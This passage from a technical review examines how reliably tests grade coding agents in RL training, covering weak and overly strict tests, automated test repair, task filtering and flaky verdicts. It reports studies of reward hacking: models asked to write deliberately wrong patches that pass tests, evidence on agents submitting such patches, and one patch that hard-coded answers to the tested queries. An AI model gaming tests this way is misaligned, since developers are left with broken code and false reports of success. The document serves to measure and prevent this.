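Later estimates are higher. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generated additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran the passing patches of the 30 best agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of those patches, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Because these patches were real submissions, the result is more relevant to training than a count of patches written to fool the tests. But if some of the new tests are too narrow, they will have rejected correct patches as well, and the true share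 of wrong patches is lower.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches that were intended to pass the project's tests, then applied each patch in the task's own container and ran those tests. On SWE-bench Verified, at least one wrong patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks (29%). The model succeeded on nine of these in its first attempts, and on the other five after seeing why its earlier patches had failed. Rajan then tried 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, an open collection that developers use for training. Sixteen gave a clear result, and a wrong patch passed on four of them on the first and only attempt. Rajan also built a procedure for repairing weak tests.

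The samples are so small that, even if Rajan had drawn the tasks at random, 14 out of 49 would be compatible with a true rate from 18% to 42%, and four out of 16 with a rate from 10% to nearly 50%. All 49 of the Verified tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 repositories, Django and the astronomy library Astropy, so they provide no evidence about the other ten. Rajan's definition counts a task as hackable if one of these patches passes, without a separate check that the patch is wrong. On the other hand, a stronger model or more attempts might have broken more tasks.

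Even when a wrong patch could pass a task's tests, agents may never submit one. Rajan looked for evidence that they do in the public results of 134 model submissions to SWE-bench Verified. For each submission, he compared the pass rate on the 14 flagged tasks with the pass rate on the 35 unflagged ones, comparing tasks that human reviewers had rated as similarly difficult. On average, submissions scored 14.14 percentage points higher on the flagged tasks (95% confidence interval 11.80 to 16.48), and 123 of the 134 scored higher on them. Rajan takes this as evidence that models do submit wrong patches that pass, and do so more often where the tests are weak.

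The confidence interval is much too narrow for that conclusion. It treats the submissions as 134 separate pieces of evidence, but they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 flagged tasks happen to be easier than the other 35, nearly every submission will score higher on them, and adding another hundred submissions won't correct the accident. The uncertainty that matters comes from the number of tasks. Suppose that the share of submissions solving a task varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of the difference is then

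30 × √(1/14 + 1/35) ≈ 9.5 points,

and the 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to +33. The real spread may be somewhat larger or smaller, but an interval of this width can't exclude zero. Rajan also found no more variation among the submissions than chance would produce, which is unsurprising when they all sat the same exam.

Even a real difference would not show that the extra passes were wrong. Weakly tested tasks may be easier, for example because a maintainer making a small fix writes only a small test. The gap was 25.64 points before Rajan adjusted for human ratings of difficulty, which account for nearly half of it, and a finer measure might account for more. He reasonably decided against using the models' own success rates to measure difficulty, because wrong patches that pass would inflate them, but that leaves no way to tell an easy task from a weakly tested one.

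The method of flagging tasks adds to the problem. To write a deliberately wrong patch that still passed the fail-to-pass tests, Claude had to be able to do much of the repair. It presumably managed this more often on tasks that are easy for language models.

Overly strict tests could also produce this gap. A test that demands an exact value is hard for a wrong patch to pass, so its task is likely to be among the 35 unflagged ones, but the test also rejects correct patches. In Aggarwal and Hu's data, the top 30 submissions solved 31% of tasks with overly strict tests and 88% of the rest, a difference of 57 percentage points. If tasks with overly strict tests were 25 points more common in the unflagged group than in the flagged one, that alone would produce a gap of about 14 points.

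Rajan's tests in containers are therefore good evidence that wrong patches can pass, but the comparison of scores adds little evidence of how often they do. To find out how often, someone has to examine the passing patches, as Yu and colleagues did.

### What is known about training sets

Most of these audits cover evaluation benchmarks. Training sets might be worse, because nobody has read most of their tasks. Two larger audits of open training sets suggest that both types of error are common there.

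In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual validity check, drawn from three open collections, including R2E-Gym. A language-model agent wrote plausible wrong patches and scored them with the program that would set the reward in training. A wrong patch earned the full reward on 5,351 tasks, or 30%, which is close to Rajan's four out of 16 on a sample about a thousand times larger. The agent rejected another 4,028 tasks because the tests were too restrictive or checked the wrong thing, and in 1,233 more, the tests required behaviour that the issue did not mention. The verdicts come from a single model, and the 30% again counts tasks on which a wrong patch can pass, not wrong patches that an agent submitted while trying to solve the task.

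Zhang and colleagues measured both types of error in SWE-Gym, an open training set of 2,438 tasks. Two language models looked for requirements that the tests enforced but the issue left open. For each suspect requirement, a model wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue, and the task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected that fix when run. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55%, had a test that rejects a correct patch. In about half of these verdicts, the test checked behaviour that the issue did not ask for, which OpenAI would call a wide test. The 55% figure may be somewhat high, because when two of the researchers judged 45 of the suspect requirements without knowing the models' verdicts, they agreed that the issue left 33 open.

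To measure false positives, they collected 1,854 different patches that were written by an ordinary 9-billion-parameter model and passed the tests. They counted a patch as wrong only if both language models judged it wrong and a script showed that it changed behaviour that the gold patch left alone. By this standard, 26.1% of the patches were wrong. The true share could be much higher, since another 37.3% remained undecided and the method misses patches that are merely incomplete.

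The faulty tests were concentrated in the hardest tasks, as in SWE-bench Verified. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had a test that rejected correct patches and that changing the issue text could not fix, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The faulty tasks it never solved had little effect on training, because every rollout failed in nearly all their groups. The faulty tasks it sometimes solved did more damage, because they supplied 19.5% of the groups with both passes and failures, which provide the useful comparisons.

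None of this gives the error rate in the private training sets of the large AI companies. *The Verification Horizon* comes closest to an inside account. The Qwen Team built a model-based judge to remove tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and the paper reports the share of tasks that the judge labelled good, but not how many wrong patches the tests accept or how many correct ones they reject. The judge also makes mistakes. In its best configuration, about 76% of the tasks it labelled as having matching tests and instructions did have them, according to human reviewers.

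Private sets could be cleaner than open ones, since a company can pay engineers and run several rounds of filtering. They could also be worse, because it is hard for people to read the tests in a pipeline as large as SWE-Universe. An error rate from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems were each screened by three engineers, is a poor guide in either case.

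## Adding tests and removing bad tasks

A developer who finds a faulty task can change its tests, rewrite its description or drop it. Dropping is easiest, but if faults are as common as the audits suggest, it could remove more than half of a training set. Researchers have therefore tried to repair tests automatically, starting with those that accept wrong patches.

### From a wrong patch to a new test

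The bill-splitting app has one fail-to-pass test, which splits £10.00 among three people. A developer can strengthen it in four steps:

1. Find a wrong patch that passes, usually by asking a language model to write one. Here it is the patch that adds one penny to the first share whenever the division leaves a remainder.
2. Write a test that should catch it, such as splitting £11.00 among three people.
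3. Run the new test on the gold patch, which returns 367, 367 and 366 pence. If the test's writer miscalculated and expected 368, 366 and 366, the gold patch fails and the developer discards the test.
4. Run the test on the wrong patch, which returns 367, 366 and 366. The test must fail here, or it has added nothing.

In June 2026, Rajan tried replacing the last two steps with a model's judgment. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks that his quality score had marked for repair. A model judge then voted three times on whether each test would block the wrong patch it targeted. A task counted as repaired once its score rose above a threshold, and by this measure the loop repaired 10 of the 11.

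Rajan then ran eight of these tests, and six were faulty. He added the check against the gold patch and repeated the experiment. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) failed on the gold patch, so they would have rejected the maintainers' own fix. When he applied the check to the first run's results, only three of the 11 tasks still counted as repaired, because the check discards bad tests without replacing them. Letting the model try again after each failure raised the count to nine, regardless of how the retry was worded.

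But those nine repairs still relied on the judge for the fourth step. In a revision dated November 2026, Rajan also ran the approved tests on the wrong patches. Running the code let him check 42 of the approvals that followed a successful gold check, and 16 were wrong. Only eight of the 11 tasks had accepted a wrong patch to begin with, and the loop had fully repaired two of them. Without the gold check, the judge had reported seven of these tasks repaired, but only one had been.

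In the revision, Rajan also found that the first step can produce a correct patch instead of a wrong one. For three of the 14 tasks he had called hackable in June, the only patches that passed were copies of the gold patch, which lowers his estimate of the hackable share of SWE-bench Verified from 29% to 22%. When he hid the gold patch from a newer model and asked for wrong patches, 28 of the 91 that passed were still the gold patch. A loop that starts from a copy of the gold patch is searching for a test that rejects a correct solution. Rajan now runs each candidate and the gold patch on the same six to twelve inputs and keeps only candidates that behave differently, although a patch that behaves differently can still be a valid fix.

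The loop works much better when it decides every step it can by running code. Rajan applied it to SWE-smith, an open training set built by inserting bugs into working projects. For 290 of 324 passing patches that model reviewers judged wrong, the loop produced a test that the reference fix passes and the wrong patch fails.

### Added tests that reject correct patches

A test can pass both checks and still be unfair. A test that requires shares of exactly 367, 367 and 366 pence, in that order, accepts the gold patch and rejects the one-penny patch, but it also rejects a correct patch that gives the spare pennies to the last two people. A better test would check that the shares add up to 1,100 pence and differ by at most one penny.

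The strength of the training signal depends on both error rates. Suppose a new test lowers the chance that a wrong patch passes from 0.2 to 0.05, but raises the chance that a correct one fails from 0.1 to 0.3. Youden's index falls from 0.7 to 0.65, so the signal becomes slightly weaker. The test might still be worth adding, since false positives tend to do more lasting damage, but the gain would be much smaller than the drop in false positives suggests.

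*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tests written by coding agents are unfair in this way. The study collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, averaging about 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per task, and ran each agent's tests on all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Its tests passed the usual validity check on 59.3% of tasks, meaning that they failed on the old code and passed on the gold patch. They also classified every other patch correctly on 9.2% of tasks, fewer than one in six of those that passed the check. Requiring tests to be right about every patch is a severe standard, and the study had removed tasks whose bugs most agents could easily reproduce, but the result shows that checking tests against one reference patch misses many faulty ones.

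In one example, the Caddy web server failed to start if its `default_bind` setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the old code and passed on the gold patch. But the test also required an error message if the setting was empty, although the issue didn't specify one, and it accepted only 49% of the correct patches. It also accepted a third of the wrong patches, partly because it didn't check the order of the addresses.

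Yu and colleagues, whose added tests rejected about a fifth of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, tried to prevent this by checking their tests against correct patches as well as wrong ones. GPT-5 first writes tests for code around the fix that the existing tests never run. It then writes variants of the gold patch, and three models vote on whether each variant behaves like the original. If a variant behaves differently but passes, GPT-5 adds a test to catch it. If a variant behaves the same but fails, GPT-5 loosens the test, which is too narrow. The final tests caught at least one passing patch on 251 tasks. GPT-5's initial tests accounted for 190 of these, covering more of the code raised the count to 198, and the variants added the rest.

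Even so, when the researchers read the results for all 500 tasks, they found tests tied to the gold patch in 53 of them and corrected those tests by hand. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 15.2% of passing patches instead of 19.8%. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the agent had to change how the framework passes a database password to another program. The new test uses a numeric password, and 25 agent patches fail because they don't convert it to text. The gold patch converts it, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, covers only the new way of passing the password.

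In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) added an automatic check for overfitting. They too created wrong variants of the gold patch, using 32 fixed edits (such as replacing a condition with "false") and GPT-5 mini. In one Django task, the gold patch changed one function that escapes special characters and another that turns web addresses into links. The original tests checked only the first, so a variant that broke the second passed. A new test that ran both functions in sequence caught this variant, as well as a real agent's patch that had missed the second function.

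A new test must pass on the gold patch and fail on at least one surviving variant. It must also pass after the researchers rewrite the gold patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or swapping one kind of loop for another. A model then removes tests that still seem to depend on how the gold patch is written. These last two filters reduced 1,316 candidate tests to 1,014, covering 211 tasks.

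The added tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. Li and colleagues examined 66 of the 329 rejected patches and judged all of them wrong, although elsewhere in the paper they call one rejection ambiguous. This is the best direct evidence that added tests need not reject many correct patches. But the sample is small, and even if all 66 patches were wrong, about 4% of all the rejected patches could be correct.

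The rewriting check also misses tests that require one particular output when others would be correct. It catches tests that depend on how the code is written, but every rewrite of the gold patch produces the same output, so a test that requires the maintainers' exact warning message will pass on all of them. Independently written correct patches would expose that test, but most repository tasks start with only one correct patch. Without more, only the model's screening or a person can catch it.

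### Whether better tests improve training

Programming competitions don't have this shortage, because many people solve the same problem. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used up to eight human solutions per problem to work out the expected outputs, and kept a problem's tests only if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. GPT-4o wrote some inputs directly and wrote programs to generate larger ones, including inputs designed to make slow or careless solutions fail. This cost about 23 cents per problem.

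They compared their tests with those in TACO, an existing collection, using programs written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the hardest problems, 56% of the programs that passed the new tests were correct, compared with 18% of those that passed TACO's. Averaged over all difficulty levels, the new tests accepted 92% of correct programs, while TACO's accepted 79%.

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO twice on the same roughly 5,000 problems, changing only the tests. The table gives the percentage of 105 new problems that the model solved in one attempt and in at least one of ten attempts.

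| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| Trained with the new tests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

The weaker tests slightly lowered the model's single-attempt score, and the better ones slightly raised it. With 105 problems, the gap between the two trained models is fewer than three problems in the first column and eight in the second. The direction of the effect fits the theory, but its size is uncertain.

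Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on repository tasks. They tried to strengthen the tests on the 5,351 tasks where a wrong patch had earned full reward. Each new check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established behaviour, and the gold patch still had to pass. They succeeded on 4,909 tasks (92%). They then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of these tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger tests.

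After 200 training steps, the copy with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified. The copy with the original tests scored at most 55.5% in 350 steps. During training, however, the copy with the original tests appeared to be learning faster. Liu and colleagues stopped using a task once all eight rollouts in a group passed, and by step 250 this had removed 41% of the tasks with the original tests but only 29% of those with the stronger ones. Since the tasks were identical, much of the difference probably came from wrong patches that passed the original tests.

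This is the most relevant evidence that repairing tests helps a coding agent, though most of the paper's comparisons use one run per setting. In the study of short Python problems, by contrast, repairing tests barely changed accuracy. The difference may be that repository tasks offer more ways to be partly right.

### Removing tasks

Filtering is simpler because it only requires deciding whether to keep each task. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team filters tasks with a quality judge, a language-model agent that can read the repository, run commands and inspect the tests. The judge assesses whether the instructions are clear enough for an agent to do the task and whether the tests check what the instructions ask for. One faulty task had instructions only a few words long, and another had a test that required solutions to reproduce a typo from the original code.

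The team compared the judge's decisions with human labels. Precision is the share of accepted tasks that people labeled good, and recall is the share of good tasks that the judge accepted.

| Judge's information | Clear instructions: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Task and tests | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| Plus worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
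| Plus worked examples and gold patch | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

All three versions of the judge take a majority vote of three Qwen-Max runs. The judge is good at recognising clear instructions but noticeably worse at telling whether tests match them. Even with the gold patch, it rejects 13% of the tasks whose tests match. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 47 such tasks, of which the judge accepted 41, so differences of a few points between versions mean little.

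The Qwen Team also grouped tasks by how often an internal model solved them, and found a much larger share of low-quality tasks among those it never solved. A pipeline that keeps never-solved tasks because they seem difficult will therefore collect faulty ones, but dropping them all would also lose some that are only hard. About three quarters of the never-solved tasks in Zhang and colleagues' sample had overly strict tests. The remaining quarter may include some of the most valuable tasks for a stronger model.

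The team trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model with and without the filter. The filtered run did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. These results, which the paper shows as training curves, are encouraging, but with only one comparison, the gains may be ordinary variation between runs.

Liu and colleagues tested filtering with more explicit controls. Their filter kept 7,500 of 17,861 tasks, including 1,233 whose issue text they had rewritten to state what the tests required. A model trained on this set scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points of comparison than one trained on 7,500 tasks that the filter had rejected. In an ordinary unfiltered set, about 42% of the tasks would have been ones the filter kept, so the experiment probably overstates what a developer would gain by filtering.

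The results from their finished models are also a reason for caution about the filter. The best 4-billion-parameter model trained on filtered tasks from three collections solved 65.0% of SWE-bench Verified, against 62.0% for an earlier one trained on unmodified tasks from R2E-Gym alone. Both scored 38.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. On the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, the filtered model was slightly behind overall (59.7% against 60.5%) but ahead on the Python tasks (68.1% against 64.8%). The researchers had used SWE-bench Verified to choose which checkpoint to report, which tends to inflate scores on that benchmark. The two runs also used different training settings, so the differences in scores can't be attributed to the filter alone.

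### Choosing between repair and removal

No experiment has yet compared repairing faulty tasks with removing them. The better choice probably depends on the fault. If the tests accept wrong patches but the gold patch is sound, repair is attractive because the loop has a reliable patch to check against, and Liu and colleagues succeeded on 92% of such tasks. If the tests require a reasonable detail that the issue omits, adding a sentence to the issue may be enough. If the gold patch itself doesn't fix the issue, as Liu and colleagues' judge concluded for 926 tasks, the third step of the loop is meaningless and the developer should drop the task.

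Filtering may also remove hard tasks more often than easy ones. A judge that has trouble matching tests to instructions will probably make more mistakes on large, complicated changes, so the 13% of good tasks it rejects may be harder than average. Filtering could then raise the average quality of the rewards while leaving fewer difficult tasks to learn from. Developers could check for this by having people review a sample of the rejected tasks, especially those the model has never solved. They could also set doubtful tasks aside and try them again with a stronger model, instead of deleting them.

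Repairing tasks by hand is slow but feasible for a benchmark. Dan and colleagues spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, or about 50 minutes per task. At that rate, the 4,909 tasks that Liu and colleagues strengthened automatically would have taken about 4,100 hours. Even after the repairs to SWE-Bench Pro, Rajan used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of its tasks and found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of them. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests.

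## Tests whose verdict changes between runs

Test repairs and task filters both rely on the result of running a patch, but an unchanged patch can pass one run and fail the next. A test may depend on chance, the machine may be busier, a website may be down, or somebody may have rebuilt the container. Developers can easily mistake these problems for harmless differences in how the agent works on each attempt.

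### Variation in the agent's own work

An agent's score changes from run to run even if the tests are stable, because the agent writes a different patch each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools) and two randomness settings, and ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 rollouts in total. The best and worst scores among the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

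Setting the model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most probable token, did not remove the variation. Qwen3-32B still scored between 19.8% and 25.2% with one scaffold. Small rounding differences can change a single token, which affects everything the agent does afterwards. In two such runs on a Django task, the model's first 93 tokens were identical, and then the wording diverged. The model searched a single file in one run, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed, while in the other run it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

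GRPO needs an agent's attempts at the same task to vary, because it learns by comparing their rewards. Variation in the tests is a fault, since the same patch can then receive different rewards. To tell whether a difference in reward comes from the agent or the tests, a developer can save the patch and rerun only the tests. If the verdict on the unchanged patch changes, the agent isn't the cause.

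### Where unstable verdicts come from

Tests that are flaky in the strict sense change their verdicts even on an unchanged machine, usually because of timing, order or random numbers. A test may rely on the items of a collection being in an order that the programming language doesn't guarantee, or pass only if another test has run before it.

Flaky tests may be more common in training pipelines where agents write some of the tests. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) had two language models extend more than 5,000 test files from four database systems, then ran the new tests repeatedly. The share of flaky tests was slightly higher among the new tests than among the existing ones. Of the 115 flaky tests the researchers examined, 72 relied on an order the database doesn't guarantee. The models also copied flaky checks from the files they were extending.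 When the researchers planted such a check in a file, it reappeared in about two thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL.

Those models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, are now old. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) looked at more recent practice, comparing test files from pull requests by agents and by people. Its "flakiness-candidate" rate was 0.41 for agents and 0.30 for people, mostly because agents used more random values and files. However, the rate is based on suspicious patterns in the code, and a test that opens a file can still be stable. The paper reports no results from running the tests. Both studies found a difference in the same direction, but neither shows that it is large.

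Many flaky tests fail more often when computing resources are limited. For *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (2023), Silva, Gruber and colleagues ran the tests of 52 projects 300 times under each of many limits on processor, memory, disk and network. For 46.5% of the flaky tests, the failure rate depended on these limits. Processor time mattered most, and failures became more likely with less than one processor core or one gibibyte of memory. One test failed in 2 of 300 runs with four processors and in 80 of 300 with a tenth of a processor.

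Other tests depend on something outside the container. A test that fetches a web page fails once the page moves, and a build that installs the newest version of a library may get a different one next month. Maintainers also change the benchmark, by rebuilding its container images or by removing a bad test from the required list. The verdict can be stable before and after such a change, so the change doesn't look like flakiness, and running the tests three times in a row won't reveal it.

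### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a task has 200 required tests and each fails at random once in a thousand runs. A correct patch passes all of them with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. A programmer might work for months without noticing that any one of these tests is flaky, but together they give the verifier a false-negative rate of about 18%.

An obvious remedy is to run the whole suite three times and take the majority verdict. If a single run passes with probability p, at least two out of three pass with probability

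3p² − 2p³,

which is about 91% here. Counting the same three runs test by test works far better. A given test fails at least two of its three runs only about three times in a million, so a correct patch wins all 200 votes about 99.9% of the time. Voting on the whole suite can even do harm. With 1,000 such tests, a correct patch passes a single run only 37% of the time, and a majority vote lowers this to 31%.

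Retrying only the failed tests takes less compute, but it also gives wrong patches another chance to pass. Suppose one of the 200 tests is a flaky fail-to-pass test that a certain wrong patch passes 10% of the time.

| Rule | Correct patch passes | Wrong patch passes | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 82% | 10% | 0.72 |
| One retry after a failure | 97% | 19% | 0.78 |
| Majority of three runs | 91% | 3% | 0.89 |

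Taking the majority verdict of three runs gives the strongest signal, and the third run is needed only when the first two disagree. This helps most on hard tasks, where one lucky pass can dominate a group's update.

These figures hold only if failures are independent. But on an overloaded machine, fifty tests may time out together, and an immediate retry on the same machine may fail for the same reason.

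### Screening tasks with the gold patch

Developers can also look for unstable tasks before training by repeatedly running the gold patch, the task's reference solution. If it sometimes fails, the tests or the environment are probably at fault. But rare failures take many runs to find. If the gold patch fails 5% of the time, ten runs will all pass with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

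The rule for handling a failure matters even more than the number of runs. The table compares two rules. One admits a task only if all ten runs pass, and the other allows up to ten attempts and admits the task as soon as one passes.

| How often the gold patch passes | Admitted if all ten must pass | Admitted if one of ten must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 60% | over 99.9% |
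| 80% | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 20% | almost never | 89% |

Retrying a task's correct solution until one run passes is a reasonable way to find tasks that never work, such as those with a broken container. It is useless as a test of stability, because it admits nearly every task whose correct solution fails half the time.

Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing and software for training, checked several open collections of tasks with the gold patch. Its post *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) describes retrying failures up to ten times "to separate flaky from deterministically broken" tasks, then making an independent second pass to catch noisy ones. By this method, 4,522 of the 4,578 tasks in R2E-Gym passed. The post lists flaky tests among the reasons for dropping a task, but doesn't specify whether a task was kept if it failed once and passed on a retry. If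 so, the label "verified" means that the gold patch can pass, but not that it reliably does. For another collection, SWE-rebench-V2, the company describes a stricter procedure in which it made two independent gold-patch passes and then removed flaky tasks.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a stricter screen. Its training method copies a container partway through a rollout and tries a different action from the same point, so unstable tests would make the comparison unreliable. The developers ran the tests on each gold patch three times, with different random seeds and in shuffled order, and kept the task only if every outcome was identical. This removed 166 SWE-Gym tasks (6.8%) and 9.4% of the SWE-rebench candidates. Most of the 166 had tests that depended on the order of items in a set, Python's hash randomization, or the computer's time zone.

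Prime Intellect dropped only 1.2% of R2E-Gym. The collections differ, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. Shuffling also causes failures in tests that would never fail in their usual order, so the 6.8% overestimates the share of tasks that are unstable in normal grading. On the other hand, a test that fails 5% of the time will pass all three runs 86% of the time and go undetected.

Strict screening also changes the mix of training tasks. Prime Intellect's 56 rejected tasks came mostly from aiohttp and tornado, two libraries for network programming, where timing and connections are part of the work. A developer who drops every unstable task will train the agent on fewer problems of this type.

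### Re-running an archive of old evaluations

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how often verdicts change. Ding and colleagues used the published archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent rewrites its own program and test results help to select among the versions. From the archive's 6,006 evaluations of agent versions on SWE-bench Verified tasks, they took 1,929, reapplied the saved patches and ran the tests for each six times, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Because the patches were fixed, variation in the agent's own behavior could not affect the verdicts.

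Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave different verdicts across the three runs with four processors, and both were on the same Sphinx task. Cutting the processor time changed the majority verdict on those two and no others. This is much less instability than the screening results would suggest, but SWE-bench Verified is heavily screened and the researchers kept the tests in their normal order. The sample is also less varied than its size might suggest, because it covers 200 tasks from three Python projects. If the evaluations were independent, the true rate of instability would probably be below 0.33%. Counting by task instead raises that limit to 2.35%.

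More verdicts differed from the archive's records. In 23 evaluations, or 1.2%, all six new runs agreed with one another and contradicted the old result. These came from four tasks:

- Seven, on an Astropy task, followed a change to the list of required tests.
- Nine, on two Sphinx tasks, involved tests that fetch a web page. The original runs had a network connection and the new ones did not.
- Seven, on a Django task, had no clear cause. The patches passed all 42 runs on the first machine. On a second machine they failed all 42, with the same type of database error as in the original records.

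The Django task shows why repeated runs on one machine are not enough, because a developer using either machine alone would have concluded that the verdict was stable.

Ding and colleagues also repeated the experiment with container images that the benchmark's maintainers had since rebuilt. The majority verdict changed on 16 evaluations (0.83%). In eight of these, all on Astropy, the patch failed every run with the old images and passed every run with the new ones. The old and new images contained different versions of pytest, the program that runs the tests, but the researchers did not establish that this caused the changes.

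None of these changes reversed either of the two decisions the study examined. The best version of the agent remained the best, and the full system still ranked above two reduced versions of it. This is reassuring only for decisions with similar margins. The best version solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change in the runner-up's favour. Ding and colleagues also kept the search history fixed, although a different early verdict could have led the system to develop a different agent. A different verdict could also change the course of training, because each reward changes the model that makes the next attempt.

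### Grading without a network

If tests fail when a website is down, developers can put everything the tests need inside the container and disconnect it from the network. Developers also block the network to stop agents from downloading answers. But an offline grader would reject a correct patch that needs a library missing from the container.

Ding and colleagues tested this with SWE-Bench Pro, whose original grader has an option to turn the network off. After deciding what would count as a problem, they graded patches that the benchmark had accepted, both with and without this option. The grading conditions really differed for only 59 of the 281 usable patches. These were for projects in the programming language Go, whose tests may download missing libraries when they run. All 59 still passed with the network off.

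Even if the patches were independent, the true rejection rate could still be nearly 5% after that result, by the same arithmetic as for 59 clean runs of a gold patch. The patches came from only 25 tasks, so up to 11% of tasks could be affected. The researchers wanted to know whether the rate reached 3%, but ruling that out would have taken 99 independent patches. They extended the study to 63 more Go tasks, but one gold patch crashed in a run that should have passed, which made the extension inconclusive under their rules. The same crash caused the only two rejections, each in one run out of three.

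A different method of offline grading did cause rejections. Lego-RL, an open system for training coding agents, downloads the modules that the gold patch needs and stores them in a cache for the grader. Ding and colleagues rebuilt this cache for 11 tasks whose gold patch changes the project's modules. The gold patch passed on all 11, but six of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted failed in every run. In one task from flipt, three models had each used a release of a version-comparison library that the gold patch didn't use. Their code could not build, so it would have earned the same reward as a broken patch.

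All six passed once the researchers supplied the modules that each patch had requested. The 40% rejection rate is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers chose tasks where it was likely. In the main study and its extension, only five tasks qualified for this cache, and no accepted patch lost its passing verdict on them. The six cases show that the usual validity check can't detect this fault, since the cache always contains what the gold patch needs.

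### Memory limits, time limits and outages

An agent needs memory and time while it works as well as when the grader runs the tests, so resource limits can change its score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model under six resource settings. The strictest setting killed a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even for a moment, and the most generous had no limit. The model scored six percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

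Extra memory produced this gap by preventing crashes and by making the tasks easier. Tripling the memory allowance cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but barely changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost four, because the agent could now install large libraries or run heavy programs that were previously impossible. In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

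Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the system kills the container. It advises setting the two so that scores at both levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended resources met this condition.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to calibrate version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose settings that would not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks whose instructions, environments or tests were flaky or badly specified. Their new numbering system shows how much users need to redo after an update. A change to the agent's environment requires new rollouts, a change to the tests requires only regrading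 the old patches, and a minor fix such as pinning a dependency requires neither.

An eight-hour limit suits an evaluation better than training, where thousands of rollouts may have to finish before the next update. Developers will usually want tighter limits for training, and these affect what the model learns. If the system kills containers that install large libraries, those attempts receive no reward, and training pushes the model towards lighter methods. Developers may want this effect, but they should choose it deliberately.

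Training at scale also puts many agents on each machine. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek runs its agents, which can hold about 380,000 containers and virtual machines at once on some 160 machines. This is possible because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, and about 90% of the containers use at most 5% of the processor time they request. But in DeepSeek's tests, programs sharing a processor core slowed time-sensitive tasks by 45.2%, and better scheduling reduced this to 17.3%. Either slowdown could make a test with a tight time limit fail.

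Huang and colleagues also warn that outages can corrupt rewards by making agents fail tasks. If the server that supplies software packages goes down, every agent that needs a package may fail, however good its work. Unlike the random failures in the earlier calculations, these happen together and can affect a large part of one update. DeepSeek therefore runs several copies of each such service and redirects traffic within seconds when one fails. Agents also cause some failures themselves. One searched every file on the system for a piece of text, which triggered a fault in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and crashed it. Containers can share a kernel, so a crash may end other agents' rollouts too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that agents frequently crashed their environments by accident during training. Neither paper gives the share of rewards that these failures corrupted.

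### Choosing a remedy

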